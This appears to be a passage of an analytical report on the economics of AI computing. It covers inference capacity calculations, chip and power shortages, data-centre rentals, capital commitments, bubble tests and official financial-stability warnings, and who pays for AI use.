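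Answering a request involves arithmetic and moving data to and from memory. The chips can do both at once, so a request takes roughly as long as the slower of the two. To read a prompt of 8,000 tokens, a rack needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic for each user. Moving the parameters from memory adds very little time because the rack fetches them once for all the tokens, so arithmetic limits how fast the rack can read prompts.

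When writing, however, the rack is limited by memory speed, because it must fetch the parameters again for every token. For a 1,000-token answer, those fetches take 868 milliseconds, however many users share them. Fetching the results stored from each user's own prompt adds about half a millisecond per user.

Software can overlap the two stages, reading the next prompts while it writes the current answers. For a batch of B users, the time for a full round in milliseconds is then about

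t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

where the first term is arithmetic and the second is memory traffic. A single user gets an answer in about 870 milliseconds, and the rack produces 1,150 tokens a second. With 869 users, a round takes about 1,300 milliseconds and the rack produces 667,000 tokens a second. Everyone waits half as long again, but total output rises 580-fold. Beyond that point arithmetic becomes the limit, and extra users only slow each other down.

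Real racks fall short of this. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs and estimated that chips achieve about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. It also allowed for speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. It put the output of each older Blackwell rack at about 400,000 tokens a second. The 27,000 racks of that type would therefore produce 10.8 billion tokens a second, and the newer racks would bring the total to about 20 billion.

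That figure is for short requests. Longer prompts reduce it drastically:

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Output tokens per second | Tokens read and written per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | 65 billion |

Output falls 40-fold from the top row to the bottom, mostly because an agent on a long task reads 16 times as much text for each answer. The total text the racks handle, shown in the last column, falls less than threefold.

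That smaller fall is the actual effect of longer text. The model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so the arithmetic per token grows with the length of the text. Each user's stored results also grow, which reduces the benefit of sharing. With 8,000-token prompts, fetching the stored results of about 1,800 users takes as long as fetching the parameters, but with 128,000-token prompts it takes only about 120 users to reach that point.

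#### Comparing capacity with use

Actual traffic looks small compared with these totals. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. That figure includes tokens read as well as written, so the fair comparison is with the last column, where it is 3 to 8 per cent of capacity.

That is hard to reconcile with the rationing of the same spring, but the calculation leaves out several limits on capacity. It counts all chips sold, including those not yet installed. It assumes that they all serve users, although the leading developers use more than half of theirs for development. Some popular models are probably much larger than Kimi K2.6. Demand is also concentrated in working hours, so a developer can run short every afternoon and have spare machines at night. For that reason, Alderson expected companies to offer more generous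 limits off-peak.

The argument that computing capacity is short depends on how much software engineers might use AI in future. Epoch AI based its estimates on use at Meta and Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers may spend $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the 14 million or so engineers who use AI every day all used it at these rates, they would need between 0.2 and 4 billion output tokens a second. The higher figure is a fifth of capacity for short requests, two-thirds for medium ones, and eight times capacity for the longest.

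But the eightfold excess is too high. Epoch AI's budget calculation assumes 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens. An engineer spending $300 a day on 128,000-token requests would get roughly a quarter as many output tokens as the calculation assumes, so demand would be about twice capacity. The calculation also assumes that the racks process every prompt from scratch, whereas an agent can often reuse the stored results of text it has already processed. Long tasks still need far more computing than chat does, but the point at which capacity runs out is very uncertain.

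#### Supply and demand in a race

Epoch AI expects the capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow 3.4-fold a year. Its proxies for demand, including Google's token count, were growing about tenfold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple each year, and traffic that uses 3 to 8 per cent of capacity would fill it within about two to three and a half years.

A tenfold growth rate now looks too high. Google's count grew 6.7-fold in the year to May, and Matsuoka puts the underlying growth in demand at two- to threefold. At threefold growth, supply stays ahead indefinitely. The forecast of a worsening shortage therefore depends more on the assumed growth in demand than on the details of the chips.

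The capacity to run AI agents has also grown faster than Epoch AI projected in May. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could handle nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as before. Broadcom, which makes Google's own AI chips, also doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Its third-quarter shipments equal a tenth of all the AI computing power that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

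### Chips without power

A chip needs a finished building with electricity and cooling to run, so chips can sit idle even when computing capacity is short. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that the company might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Connecting a large site to the grid can take years. The trade publication Capacity reports that New York has imposed a moratorium on new connections for the largest data centres after requests for nearly 12 gigawatts accumulated.

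A shortage of memory keeps AI chips from being finished. Alderson estimates that the supply of memory chips limits AI infrastructure to about 15 gigawatts until 2027, and that the shortage will ease substantially only when new factories open in 2028. Intel's chief executive also predicted relief in 2028. Ordinary computer memory competes for the same factory space, and the price of one common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

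Suppliers have good reason to expand cautiously. Heim says that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, could go bankrupt if it built a factory and could not keep it running at about 80 per cent of capacity. Gas turbine makers, whose market was flat for a decade, are just as wary. This caution prolongs the shortage but limits the size of any later glut.

#### Zitron's warehouse estimate

In *Where're All The AI Chips?*, Zitron (2026) argues that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases of chips that buyers will take years to install, and estimates that more than $200 billion worth of chips are in storage. The estimate starts from $374 billion that companies' accounts list as "construction in progress", meaning money spent on assets not yet in use.

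That category also covers buildings, power equipment and chips being installed, so the estimate is right only if more than half of the total is chips in storage. The total equals about six months of capital expenditure at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. If equipment normally takes half a year to go into service, the accounts would look much the same without any hoarding.

Zitron also compares chip sales with data centre construction. Three million Blackwell chips would need about 3.6 gigawatts. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, two buildings of about 103 megawatts each took two years to complete. The chips would fill about 35 such buildings. Zitron searched for large data centres begun in 2023 or 2024 and found hardly any finished. Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* estimates that 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity came into service in 2025,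 while Nvidia was selling 1.6 gigawatts of chips a quarter.

At that rate, a year's sales exceed a year's installations by 3.4 gigawatts, or about two quarters of sales. Zitron's own numbers suggest a delay of about six months, the upper end of Epoch AI's assumed range of three to six months. A large stock of idle chips is normal when sales grow this fast, because a big share of all chips ever sold was sold in the past few months.

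Searching for finished sites also misses much of the capacity already in use. Large campuses open one building at a time, so chips in the first can serve customers while others are still being built. Companies also refit older data centres, as Zitron accepts. Microsoft's claims of adding a gigawatt a quarter referred to its total capacity, which includes ordinary servers. Bloomberg's finding that only about 2 of the company's 12 gigawatts were built around AI chips therefore doesn't prove Zitron's claim that Microsoft misled investors.

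*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) is the most detailed reply to claims of widespread delay. Its writers work at SemiAnalysis, which reviews permits and satellite images site by site. Over six months, their forecast of what North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by about 1 per cent, and their forecast for rented data centres changed by less than 5 per cent. SemiAnalysis sells this data to investors and chip-industry companies, so it has a financial interest in the subject, but the paper does report serious delays. One data centre in New Jersey had about 25 megawatts running in December 2025 instead of the promised 100, and the writers expect Oracle's site in New Mexico to open in 2029 instead of 2027.

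Zitron is probably wrong about the scale, but the chips sitting idle for lack of power still affect the market. They keep rental prices high now, and once they have power they will add to supply, whether or not demand has grown enough by then to use them.

### Orders placed twice

Shortages also lead buyers to order more than they need, which makes the shortage look worse than it is. Suppose a company needs 100,000 chips and expects each of two suppliers to deliver only half of what it orders, so it orders 100,000 from each. The suppliers together record demand for 200,000 chips, and both expand. When deliveries speed up, the company cancels half its orders, and recorded demand halves even though the company's needs have not changed.

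The clearest evidence of inflated requests comes from electricity. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator had requests for more than 410 gigawatts of new connections, over 87 per cent of them from data centres. The state's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 gigawatts of the queue "phantom" demand. Speculative filings slowed after Texas began charging at least $100,000 for a study and requiring proof that applicants controlled their sites.

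There is less evidence about chips. Supermicro, which builds servers, was left with about $1.4 billion of B200s after Oracle cancelled an order, apparently because Oracle preferred a faster version from Dell. At least one buyer could therefore cancel a very large order, though switching suppliers does not mean that Oracle wanted fewer chips. *The AI infrastructure paradox* (Forss, 2026) defines its paradox as a combination of over-ordering and under-building.

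Double ordering is less of a risk when buyers must pay for capacity whether or not they use it, as Anthropic must for much of the cloud capacity it has booked. But a firm contract shows only that the developer expected to need the capacity when it signed.

### SpaceX as landlord

Chips that one developer doesn't want can quickly become another's capacity. SpaceX had trouble linking its Colossus 1 site to its other data centres because of delays on the connections and mismatched chips, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It then rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The site had around 200,000 Hopper chips and an unknown number of Blackwells, so it cost Anthropic at most about $8.60 per chip-hour.

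A major developer found a tenant willing to pay a very high rent for ageing hardware, which would be strange in a glut. The developer had more chips than it could use, which could suggest a glut. But the problems that hampered training mattered less to the tenant, since a group of chips can answer users' requests without close links to distant sites.

The November news is more ambiguous. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reports that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the market rent at the time. That suggests SpaceX expects rents for older chips to keep falling.

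However, 50,000 H200s equal only about 4 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and about 1 per cent of what it will have at the end of 2026 if it has grown fourfold, as Epoch AI expected. A company that is receiving newer chips would naturally return its older ones first, even if it needed more computing overall. The hyperscalers may be less flexible, since they own most of their older chips and cannot return them.

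The lease terms matter more than this one return. *Elon Musk Spacex Google Computing Deal* (Shaw, 2026) describes SpaceX's rentals to Anthropic and Google as running on 90-day terms. A buyer convinced that the shortage would last for years would normally want to secure its supply for longer. Short terms may also suit SpaceX, if it wants its chips back for its own models, but they mean a large amount of capacity could return to the market within one quarter.

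New US rules restrict Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. Parekh (2026) argues in *AI* that this may free computing capacity for American developers in the short term.

### Developers compete with their own customers

Most of Anthropic's computing goes to research and development, so when the company imposed peak-hour limits, it was also choosing not to move more of its chips to customers. That choice can make sense, since a developer that stops improving its models may lose those customers. But it means the shortage customers face depends on how much computing the company uses for research as well as on how much users want.

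Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 for development and 40,000 for serving users. At current prices, users would fill 60,000 chips, so they face a severe shortage. If investors withdraw and the developer halves its development work, it frees 30,000 chips, and capacity for users rises to 70,000. The shortage ends and 10,000 chips sit idle, although demand from users hasn't changed.

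Whether capacity is short also depends on what users are charged. Heim observed in the spring that AI companies preferred usage limits to higher prices, so that everyone could keep using their products. Some people who hit a limit on a $20 plan would pay $100 for more, as many already do, and others would wait until the evening. High chip rents show that developers and other large buyers will pay far more than the full cost of computing, but some of them are spending investors' money.

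## Whether the investment can be a bubble while use grows

A chip that rents for several times its full cost is a good investment as long as the rent lasts. But companies are already signing contracts for data centres that will open in 2028 and 2029. Those will pay off only if use grows fast enough to fill them and everything competitors have built by then, at a high enough price.

Anthropic's shareholders could lose money even if its revenue grows quickly. After its first day of trading, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, or 26 times its third-quarter revenue scaled up to a year. Suppose that in four years it keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, and investors will pay 25 times its profit. If revenue grows by 40 per cent a year over those four years, it will nearly quadruple, but the company will be worth only about $1.63 trillion. Revenue would have to grow about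 sixfold for shareholders to earn 10 per cent a year.

### Where a bubble could lie

Shareholders in Nvidia or Microsoft need profits to grow at least as fast as the share price implies. Lenders to a data centre need only enough rent to cover interest and repayments, but they need it until the loan ends, which may be after the chips are obsolete. Investors in a model developer are betting that customers will keep paying extra for its models as cheaper ones improve. Application start-ups typically build on someone else's model, so their investors are betting that customers won't leave for a rival that uses the same model.

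In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They see the least risk in the leading chip makers, which already earn large profits, and the most in highly valued private developers, application firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects.

Andrew Ng is most optimistic about the applications that worry Wang and Chen. In *Understanding the AI Bubble*, he argues that investors put too little money into them. He says applications have to be worth more than the models and chips they run on, because revenue from applications must cover the cost of both. Yet many venture capitalists hold back because they don't know how to pick winners, whereas they understand how to spend a billion dollars on data centres. Applications must earn enough for the infrastructure to be profitable, but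 there is no guarantee that they will. Ng also runs a venture studio that builds applications. Still, his view is compatible with the more pessimistic one, since applications as a whole could be underfunded while the most fashionable start-ups are overvalued.

Ng thinks inference capacity still needs significant investment, because suppliers can't keep up and some of his own teams worry about getting enough. He accepts that companies may overbuild and have to sell at a loss, but expects customers to use the capacity anyway. Training capacity seems to him the riskiest investment. Freely available models may take customers from the companies that spend billions on training, and each year it costs less to train a model of a given ability, so a lead is hard to protect. Investors may struggle to fund inference capacity separately from training capacity, however, because developers use many of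 the same chips for both.

### What statistical tests can detect

Wang and Chen ran no tests of their own. Their verdict rests on published evidence about revenue, productivity and spending, and they propose a plan for a fuller study. It would combine measures of each company's exposure to AI, the value of its expected profits, the path of its share price, the hype around it and the likely return on its data centres. A central measure in the plan is

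residual exuberance = log(price) − log(estimated value)

A gap that keeps widening would suggest a bubble, unless the estimate omits something valuable. Small changes in the assumed profit margin or chip lifespan can drastically alter the estimate, which is one reason to test prices directly as well.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, ran such a test on the daily share prices of twelve companies and on the Nasdaq index. In simplified form, they model each day's price as

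xₜ = μ + δxₜ₋₁ + effect of recent price changes + random shock

If δ equals 1, the price moves up and down with no tendency to accelerate, but if δ is greater than 1, price rises tend to lead to larger rises, as they would in a bubble. Researchers repeat the test with each new daily price and count a bubble as having begun when the result stays above a threshold for at least two months.

AI shares have calm and turbulent periods, and an older version of the test often wrongly flags turbulence as a bubble. For 2022 to 2026, it flags eleven of the twelve companies, while the corrected version flags six: Alphabet, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia, Palantir and TSMC. At Alphabet, Micron and TSMC, the bubble began in September or October 2025 and was still under way when the data ended in early 2026. The test detects no bubble in the Nasdaq index as a whole since 2020, although it dates the dot-com bubble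 in the same index from April 1995 to September 2000.

About one company in ten would cross the threshold by chance, so six out of twelve is unlikely to be an accident. But the test uses only prices, and a share price can also accelerate because profits are accelerating. For example, Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024, but anyone who took the test as proof that Nvidia was overpriced would have sold far too early. Its shares rose from $18 in January 2023 to about $147 in November 2024, and its sales have since multiplied.

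### How fast use must grow to fill the data centres

Matsuoka approaches the problem from the other side, by calculating how much demand the planned data centres need. Under announced plans, capacity grows by 45 per cent in 2027, 40 per cent in 2028 and 30 per cent in 2029, or about 2.6-fold in total. Meanwhile, better software and smaller models reduce the data that chips must fetch from memory for each token, by an assumed 30 per cent a year. If the number of tokens is multiplied by g each year, then

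utilisation in 2029 = (g × 0.7)³ ÷ 2.6

The 0.7 means that each token takes 70 per cent as much work as it did a year earlier. The table also shows the results if the work per token falls by less or by more. A result above 100 per cent means customers want more than the machines can deliver.

| Token growth a year | Total growth, 2026–2029 | Work per token falls 15% a year | Falls 30% | Falls 45% |
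|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 80% | 45% | 22% |
| 2 times | 8 times | 189% | 106% | 51% |
| 2.5 times | 15.6 times | 369% | 206% | 100% |

In the middle case of the top row, customers use more than three times as many tokens in 2029 as in 2026, yet over half the capacity is idle. Matsuoka treats 90 per cent utilisation as the minimum for solvency. To reach it, token use must grow about 1.6 times a year if savings are 15 per cent a year, 1.9 times at 30 per cent and 2.4 times at 45 per cent. The paper says this growth must last four years, but its figures fit three. If the calculation is extended to 2030, when capacity grows by only 15 per cent, the growth needed at 30 per cent savings falls slightly, to about 1.8 times a year.

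Even Matsuoka's sceptical estimate of underlying growth in demand, two- to threefold a year, would leave the industry room to spare, but this result depends heavily on how much companies build. Epoch AI found that computing power grew 2.6-fold in a single year, as much as this calculation assumes over three years. If capacity doubled every year until 2029, tokens would have to grow about 2.8-fold a year to keep it 90 per cent full. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, tokens would have to grow 3.6-fold. Companies can't expand that fast for long without steep increases in spending, but one or two more such years would use up most of the margin.

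The formula also assumes that the machines start out exactly full. If customers already want 25 per cent more than suppliers can deliver, the middle threshold falls from 1.9 to about 1.8. It also treats growth and efficiency as independent, although cheaper tokens encourage people to use more of them. The top-right corner of the table, which combines slow growth with rapid efficiency gains, is therefore less likely than it would be if the two were independent.

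Matsuoka considers slower efficiency gains the best argument against a crash. One of the most important techniques, compressing the results that a model stores while it works, is already close to its theoretical limit. But the gains already made are permanent, and customers may not keep doubling their use.

### Why a full data centre can lose money

Utilisation measures how busy the machines are, but investors also need to know the price of the work, because income depends on the amount of work multiplied by its price. Matsuoka therefore argues for tracking dollars as well as tokens. The paper compares machines by the cost of moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) from memory to the chip.

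For a new Nvidia Blackwell system bought in 2026, that cost is about 17.4 cents, with the purchase price spread over four years. For an old H100 that its owner has already paid off, it is about 5.4 cents. Owners of old machines can therefore undercut new ones and still profit. Matsuoka assumes that ordinary work will sell for 30 per cent above the old machines' running cost, or about 7 cents, and that work for which customers insist on a leading model will sell for 40 cents. A new system then breaks even when the premium share of its work, s, satisfies

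40s + 7(1 − s) = 17.4

The answer is just over 31 per cent, but Matsuoka considers 10 to 20 per cent plausible. At 15 per cent, the average price is about 12 cents, so the owner recovers only 69 cents of each dollar of cost even if the machine is never idle.

These assumed prices are far below today's. Renting a B300, a chip of the same generation, at November's price of $10.87 an hour costs about 69 cents per petabyte, nearly ten times the assumed price of ordinary work. The calculation therefore describes what could happen after the shortage ends, and how much a 2026 buyer loses depends on how long the shortage lasts.

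The risk also depends on the year of purchase. If premium prices hold, systems bought in 2026 are the most exposed because their buyers paid peak prices for memory. If premium prices fall along with ordinary ones, systems bought in 2028 and 2029 are the most exposed, and 21 to 38 per cent of their work would need to be premium if memory stayed expensive. Systems bought in 2027 need only 8 to 11 per cent in every case.

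Matsuoka's warning sign is that token use keeps growing while spending stalls. Ramp's customers came close to that in October, when they bought over 25 per cent more tokens from OpenAI and Anthropic for almost the same amount of money. But those figures cover only one month and only American businesses, and the two developers' combined revenue had risen 48 per cent in the previous quarter.

#### Five scenarios

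Matsuoka assigns a probability to each of five outcomes for the years to 2030:

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating landlords | 25% | Demand roughly matches capacity, and owners of older machines set the price |
| Crash | 25% | Tokens grow less than 1.7-fold a year, or premium prices collapse, and recent purchases lose much of their value |
| Absorption | 20% | Tokens grow at least 2.5-fold a year and fill everything |
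| Profit moves to software | 18% | Premium prices hold, and companies that direct work between models earn the most |
| Geopolitical split | 12% | Export controls divide the market |

These are one author's judgements, not calculated with a formula. The probability of a crash was 15 per cent in an early draft, rose to 30 per cent, and fell to 25 per cent after reviewers objected that the evidence covered only a few weeks. The paper discloses that Claude helped to write it and ChatGPT helped to review it, so products of two of the most affected companies contributed to the assessment.

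Use could still be growing by 60 per cent a year in the crash scenario. In one of the paper's projections, annual growth in token use slows from threefold in 2026 to 1.1-fold in 2030, while the computing work per token falls by 35 per cent a year. Token use still rises every year, but demand for hardware peaks around 2028, and by 2030 the machines are less than 60 per cent busy.

### Spending and revenue in 2026

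Estimates of this year's capital expenditure differ mainly because they count different things. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $515 billion in the first nine months, Fitzgerald reports, and forecast $720–740 billion for the full year. Those totals include spending unrelated to generative AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model that estimates AI-related spending at about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) gives the highest estimate for this year, nearly $800 billion from FactSet, which also counts customer prepayments and finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases).

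A company can lower its forecast without wanting less capacity. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered data-centre space late.

In the third quarter the four companies spent $210 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion. That is 13 cents of revenue for each dollar of investment, but the comparison is unfair because the equipment will earn money for years. Wang and Chen suggest a better test:

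AI revenue per year ≥ (investment ÷ useful life) + operating costs + (cost of capital × capital invested)

If the whole $730 billion goes into AI equipment that lasts five years, and investors want a 10 per cent return, the investment must bring in $146 billion a year to replace the equipment and, at first, $73 billion a year for investors. That is $219 billion a year before electricity and staff. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue of $108 billion a year. If both spend 58 cents of each dollar on computing, as Anthropic does, about $63 billion a year goes to the owners of data centres.

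That leaves a large gap, though the comparison overstates it. The four companies also use their machines for advertising, ordinary cloud services and their own AI products, and they rarely report AI revenue separately. Buildings also last much longer than five years. If developers' spending on computing doubled every year, it would cover the $219 billion in less than two years, but by then the companies would have at least another year's investment to pay for.

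### Contracts for future computing

Capital expenditure understates what companies have promised to spend. At the end of October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to leases, buildings, energy and equipment, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an automated news summary. Alphabet had committed over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta over $800 billion.

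Anthropic's commitments are easier to compare with the revenue that must pay for them. Tully counts $630 billion across seven contracts in Anthropic's prospectus, including equipment leases. Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion (70 per cent) of that. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) counts $417 billion under contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 and $125–150 billion for capacity that arrives between 2028 and 2031. Kahn's figure of at least $475 billion covers only cloud purchases. Adding these totals would count many contracts more than once.

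The $441 billion equals about six and a half years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, and 32 times the future revenue its customers have contracted to pay. The company had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its share sale, which raised another $81.3 billion. Together, these would cover less than half of the $441 billion. Anthropic doesn't have to pay it all at once, since some contracts last up to 20 years, but it can't reduce the total much if customers leave.

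Anthropic can cancel contracts worth about $189 billion. Agreements with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029 may make up much of this, if Shaw is right that those rentals run on 90-day terms. Anthropic has also begun to equip its own data centres. Forlini reports that the five-year leases for these will cost $125.2 billion before interest. The leases may make computing cheaper in the long run, but they leave Anthropic with more of the risk that the machines stand idle.

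Adding Anthropic's commitments to those of the cloud companies can also count the same investment twice. When Anthropic commits to rent computing capacity from Google, Google may commit to buy the chips and power for the data centre that provides it. Both commitments become harder to meet if Anthropic's customers spend less than expected.

### Official warnings

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, is the most recent official assessment. It describes AI financing as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. It also credits AI investment with supporting global growth.

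The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Bank had earlier counted about $450 billion of AI debt issued by the start of October, a figure that presumably includes other borrowers and types of loan. The Bank puts hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion, and says these could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell.

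The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that current valuations depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations", and that companies' investments in their own customers make real demand hard to judge. It describes banks' direct exposure to a fall in AI assets as limited, but notes that banks are closely linked to investment funds and other lenders that are more exposed.

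Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) of the International Monetary Fund list an AI-driven market correction among three growing risks in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. They add that rising interest rates on government debt could lower the value of AI assets, because investors would discount future profits more heavily. AI shares could therefore fall sharply even if AI meets investors' expectations.

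These institutions are responsible for preparing for bad outcomes, and none of them estimates the probability of a crash. Their warnings are stronger evidence that a correction would spread than that prices are wrong. The growth of borrowing is their most important new information, because borrowers have to make their payments on time even if the investment pays off slowly, while shareholders can wait. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England already expected outside investors to finance about half of a $5 trillion, five-year expansion, mostly through debt.

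### The case for a bubble and the case against

Someone can accept every figure for growth in use and still believe there is a bubble. Today's profits depend on a shortage, and SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) argues that the bubble will burst if the shortage ends before use and income catch up with investment. Scarce memory, chip packaging and power delay the point at which buyers have a real choice, and with it the discovery that companies have built too much. Once memory factories and power connections are ready, a lot of capacity may arrive at once. Prices would then fall towards the running cost of old machines, while buyers still owed hundreds of billions of dollars on contracts signed during the shortage.

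Matsuoka sees another warning in Meta's and SpaceX's decisions to rent out computing capacity. Few companies know more about future demand for AI, and both concluded that they could spare some of their chips. This evidence is only suggestive, because a company may rent out machines that are poorly suited to its own work, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1.

The counterargument is that much of the investment is already earning a return. At November's rents, owners of new chips could recover their money in about a year, which would protect them if rents later fell steeply. Developers are also earning more from the computing they buy. Tully reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing cost rose from less than 70 cents in late 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. It slipped to about $1.72 in the third quarter, when the company bought expensive capacity at short notice. If the combined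 revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic only doubled each year, far slower than its recent growth, it would still reach an annual rate of about $430 billion by late 2028. Meanwhile, shortages of power and memory limit overbuilding, and companies can still postpone projects they have not contracted for.

This reply is convincing for machines that are already running and rented at high prices. It is much weaker for data centres that will open in 2028 and 2029. Their owners will sell into a market with far more capacity, and the developers who have promised to rent these data centres depend on customers who have made few promises themselves. An investment bubble is therefore more likely in those later contracts, and in share prices based on the assumption that all of them will be paid, than in the chips that serve users today.

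## Who pays for the use

AI developers have promised to rent data centres in 2028, but they can pay the rent only if their customers pay them. The optimists' last premise is that those customers are spending their own money.

Money for AI use comes from four main places. Many customers pay out of their wages or business earnings. Some start-ups pay with their investors' money. Developers let many people use their models free or below cost. Platforms such as Google add AI to products that already make money from advertising or subscriptions.

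### How much each group pays

The table gives rough estimates for 2026. Its rows measure different things, so they don't add up to 100 per cent.

| Who pays | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, third quarter | 18–31% |
| Businesses, including start-ups | The same revenue | about 70–80% |
| Start-ups' investors | The same revenue | unknown, but below about 65% |
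| OpenAI, for free users | People who use ChatGPT each week | about 90% |
| Google, for AI in its own products | Tokens processed worldwide | below about 24% |

About half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers and half from businesses, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Sacra reports that Anthropic earned 21 per cent of its revenue from subscriptions in the first nine months of the year and the rest from usage-based charges. Anthropic's subscribers include both individuals and companies, so the share of revenue that individuals pay could fall within a wide range.

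Kharazian estimates that 1 per cent of businesses supply 80 per cent of the two developers' business revenue. Those heavy users, many of them backed by venture capital, would account for 55 to 65 per cent of all the revenue in the table. The share that comes from start-ups' investors must be lower, since many of these companies also have earnings of their own.

Cursor, a start-up that sells a programming tool, shows how investors can pay for use. In early 2026 it was reportedly paying Anthropic about $650 million a year while earning $500 million, according to *I was wrong about the AI bubble*. Even if Cursor had paid Anthropic everything it earned, its investors would have had to cover the other $150 million, or 23 per cent of the bill. If investors covered the same share for all the heaviest users, they would be supplying 13 to 15 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. This is only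 an illustration, because a profitable finance company needs no such help and a start-up without customers may need investors to pay the whole bill.

Cursor then reduced its dependence on Anthropic. In March 2026 it launched its own model, built on an openly published Chinese model and priced at about a tenth of Claude Opus 4.6. By April it was making a slight gross profit on business customers, though it still lost money on individual developers. A start-up that runs short of money can therefore keep its users by moving them to a cheaper model. Use then continues, but the original supplier loses revenue.

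#### Free users and existing products

ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, and OpenAI had just over 100 million paying customers a month later, so about nine in ten users pay nothing. Their share of the computing is probably much smaller, but OpenAI doesn't publish how much more computing a paying user needs than a free one. If a paying user needs three times as much, free users account for 75 per cent of the total. At ten times as much, their share is 47 per cent, and at thirty times, it is 23 per cent.

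Advertisers have begun to pay for some of the free use. OpenAI started showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and by August they were on track to bring in $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is about $1.10 a year for each free user, enough to buy 42 ordinary requests of the size Epoch AI assumes at the published price of Claude Sonnet 5.5. Running a cheaper model costs OpenAI less than that price, but a free user who asks several questions a day probably still costs more than the advertisements shown to them bring in.

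Google pays for its AI search summaries mainly out of advertising revenue. Office software companies can add AI features and raise the price for every subscriber, including those who never use them. Google's 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month equal about 24 per cent of the world total that Epoch AI cites. Google's count includes tokens that cloud customers buy, so its own products must account for a smaller share. Microsoft and Meta publish no comparable figures for AI in their own products.

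### The case that investors are paying

*The AI Demand Bubble* (Zitron, 2026) argues that record growth at Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses mostly reflects spending by OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes it weaker evidence that customers want AI than it appears. In Zitron's view, neither developer can survive without tens of billions of dollars a year from investors. Some of those investors are the cloud companies, so their own money comes back to them as revenue.

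Zitron says the two developers account for over 70 per cent of the cloud companies' AI revenue. He takes the figure from outside analysts, who have to estimate both the developers' bills and the cloud companies' AI revenue. Zitron himself complains that the three companies don't report that revenue separately. Microsoft came closest in early 2026, when it gave a run rate of $37 billion for its AI business, but it didn't update the figure the next quarter.

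OpenAI's accounts allow a rough check of the 70 per cent figure for Microsoft. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) first reported these audited accounts, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), which is 46 per cent of Microsoft's later run rate. OpenAI's payments would have had to grow by half by early 2026 to reach 70 per cent. This is plausible because OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025, though it was also renting from more suppliers. The two figures may also not be fully comparable, since OpenAI's payments may include items that Microsoft doesn't count as AI revenue.

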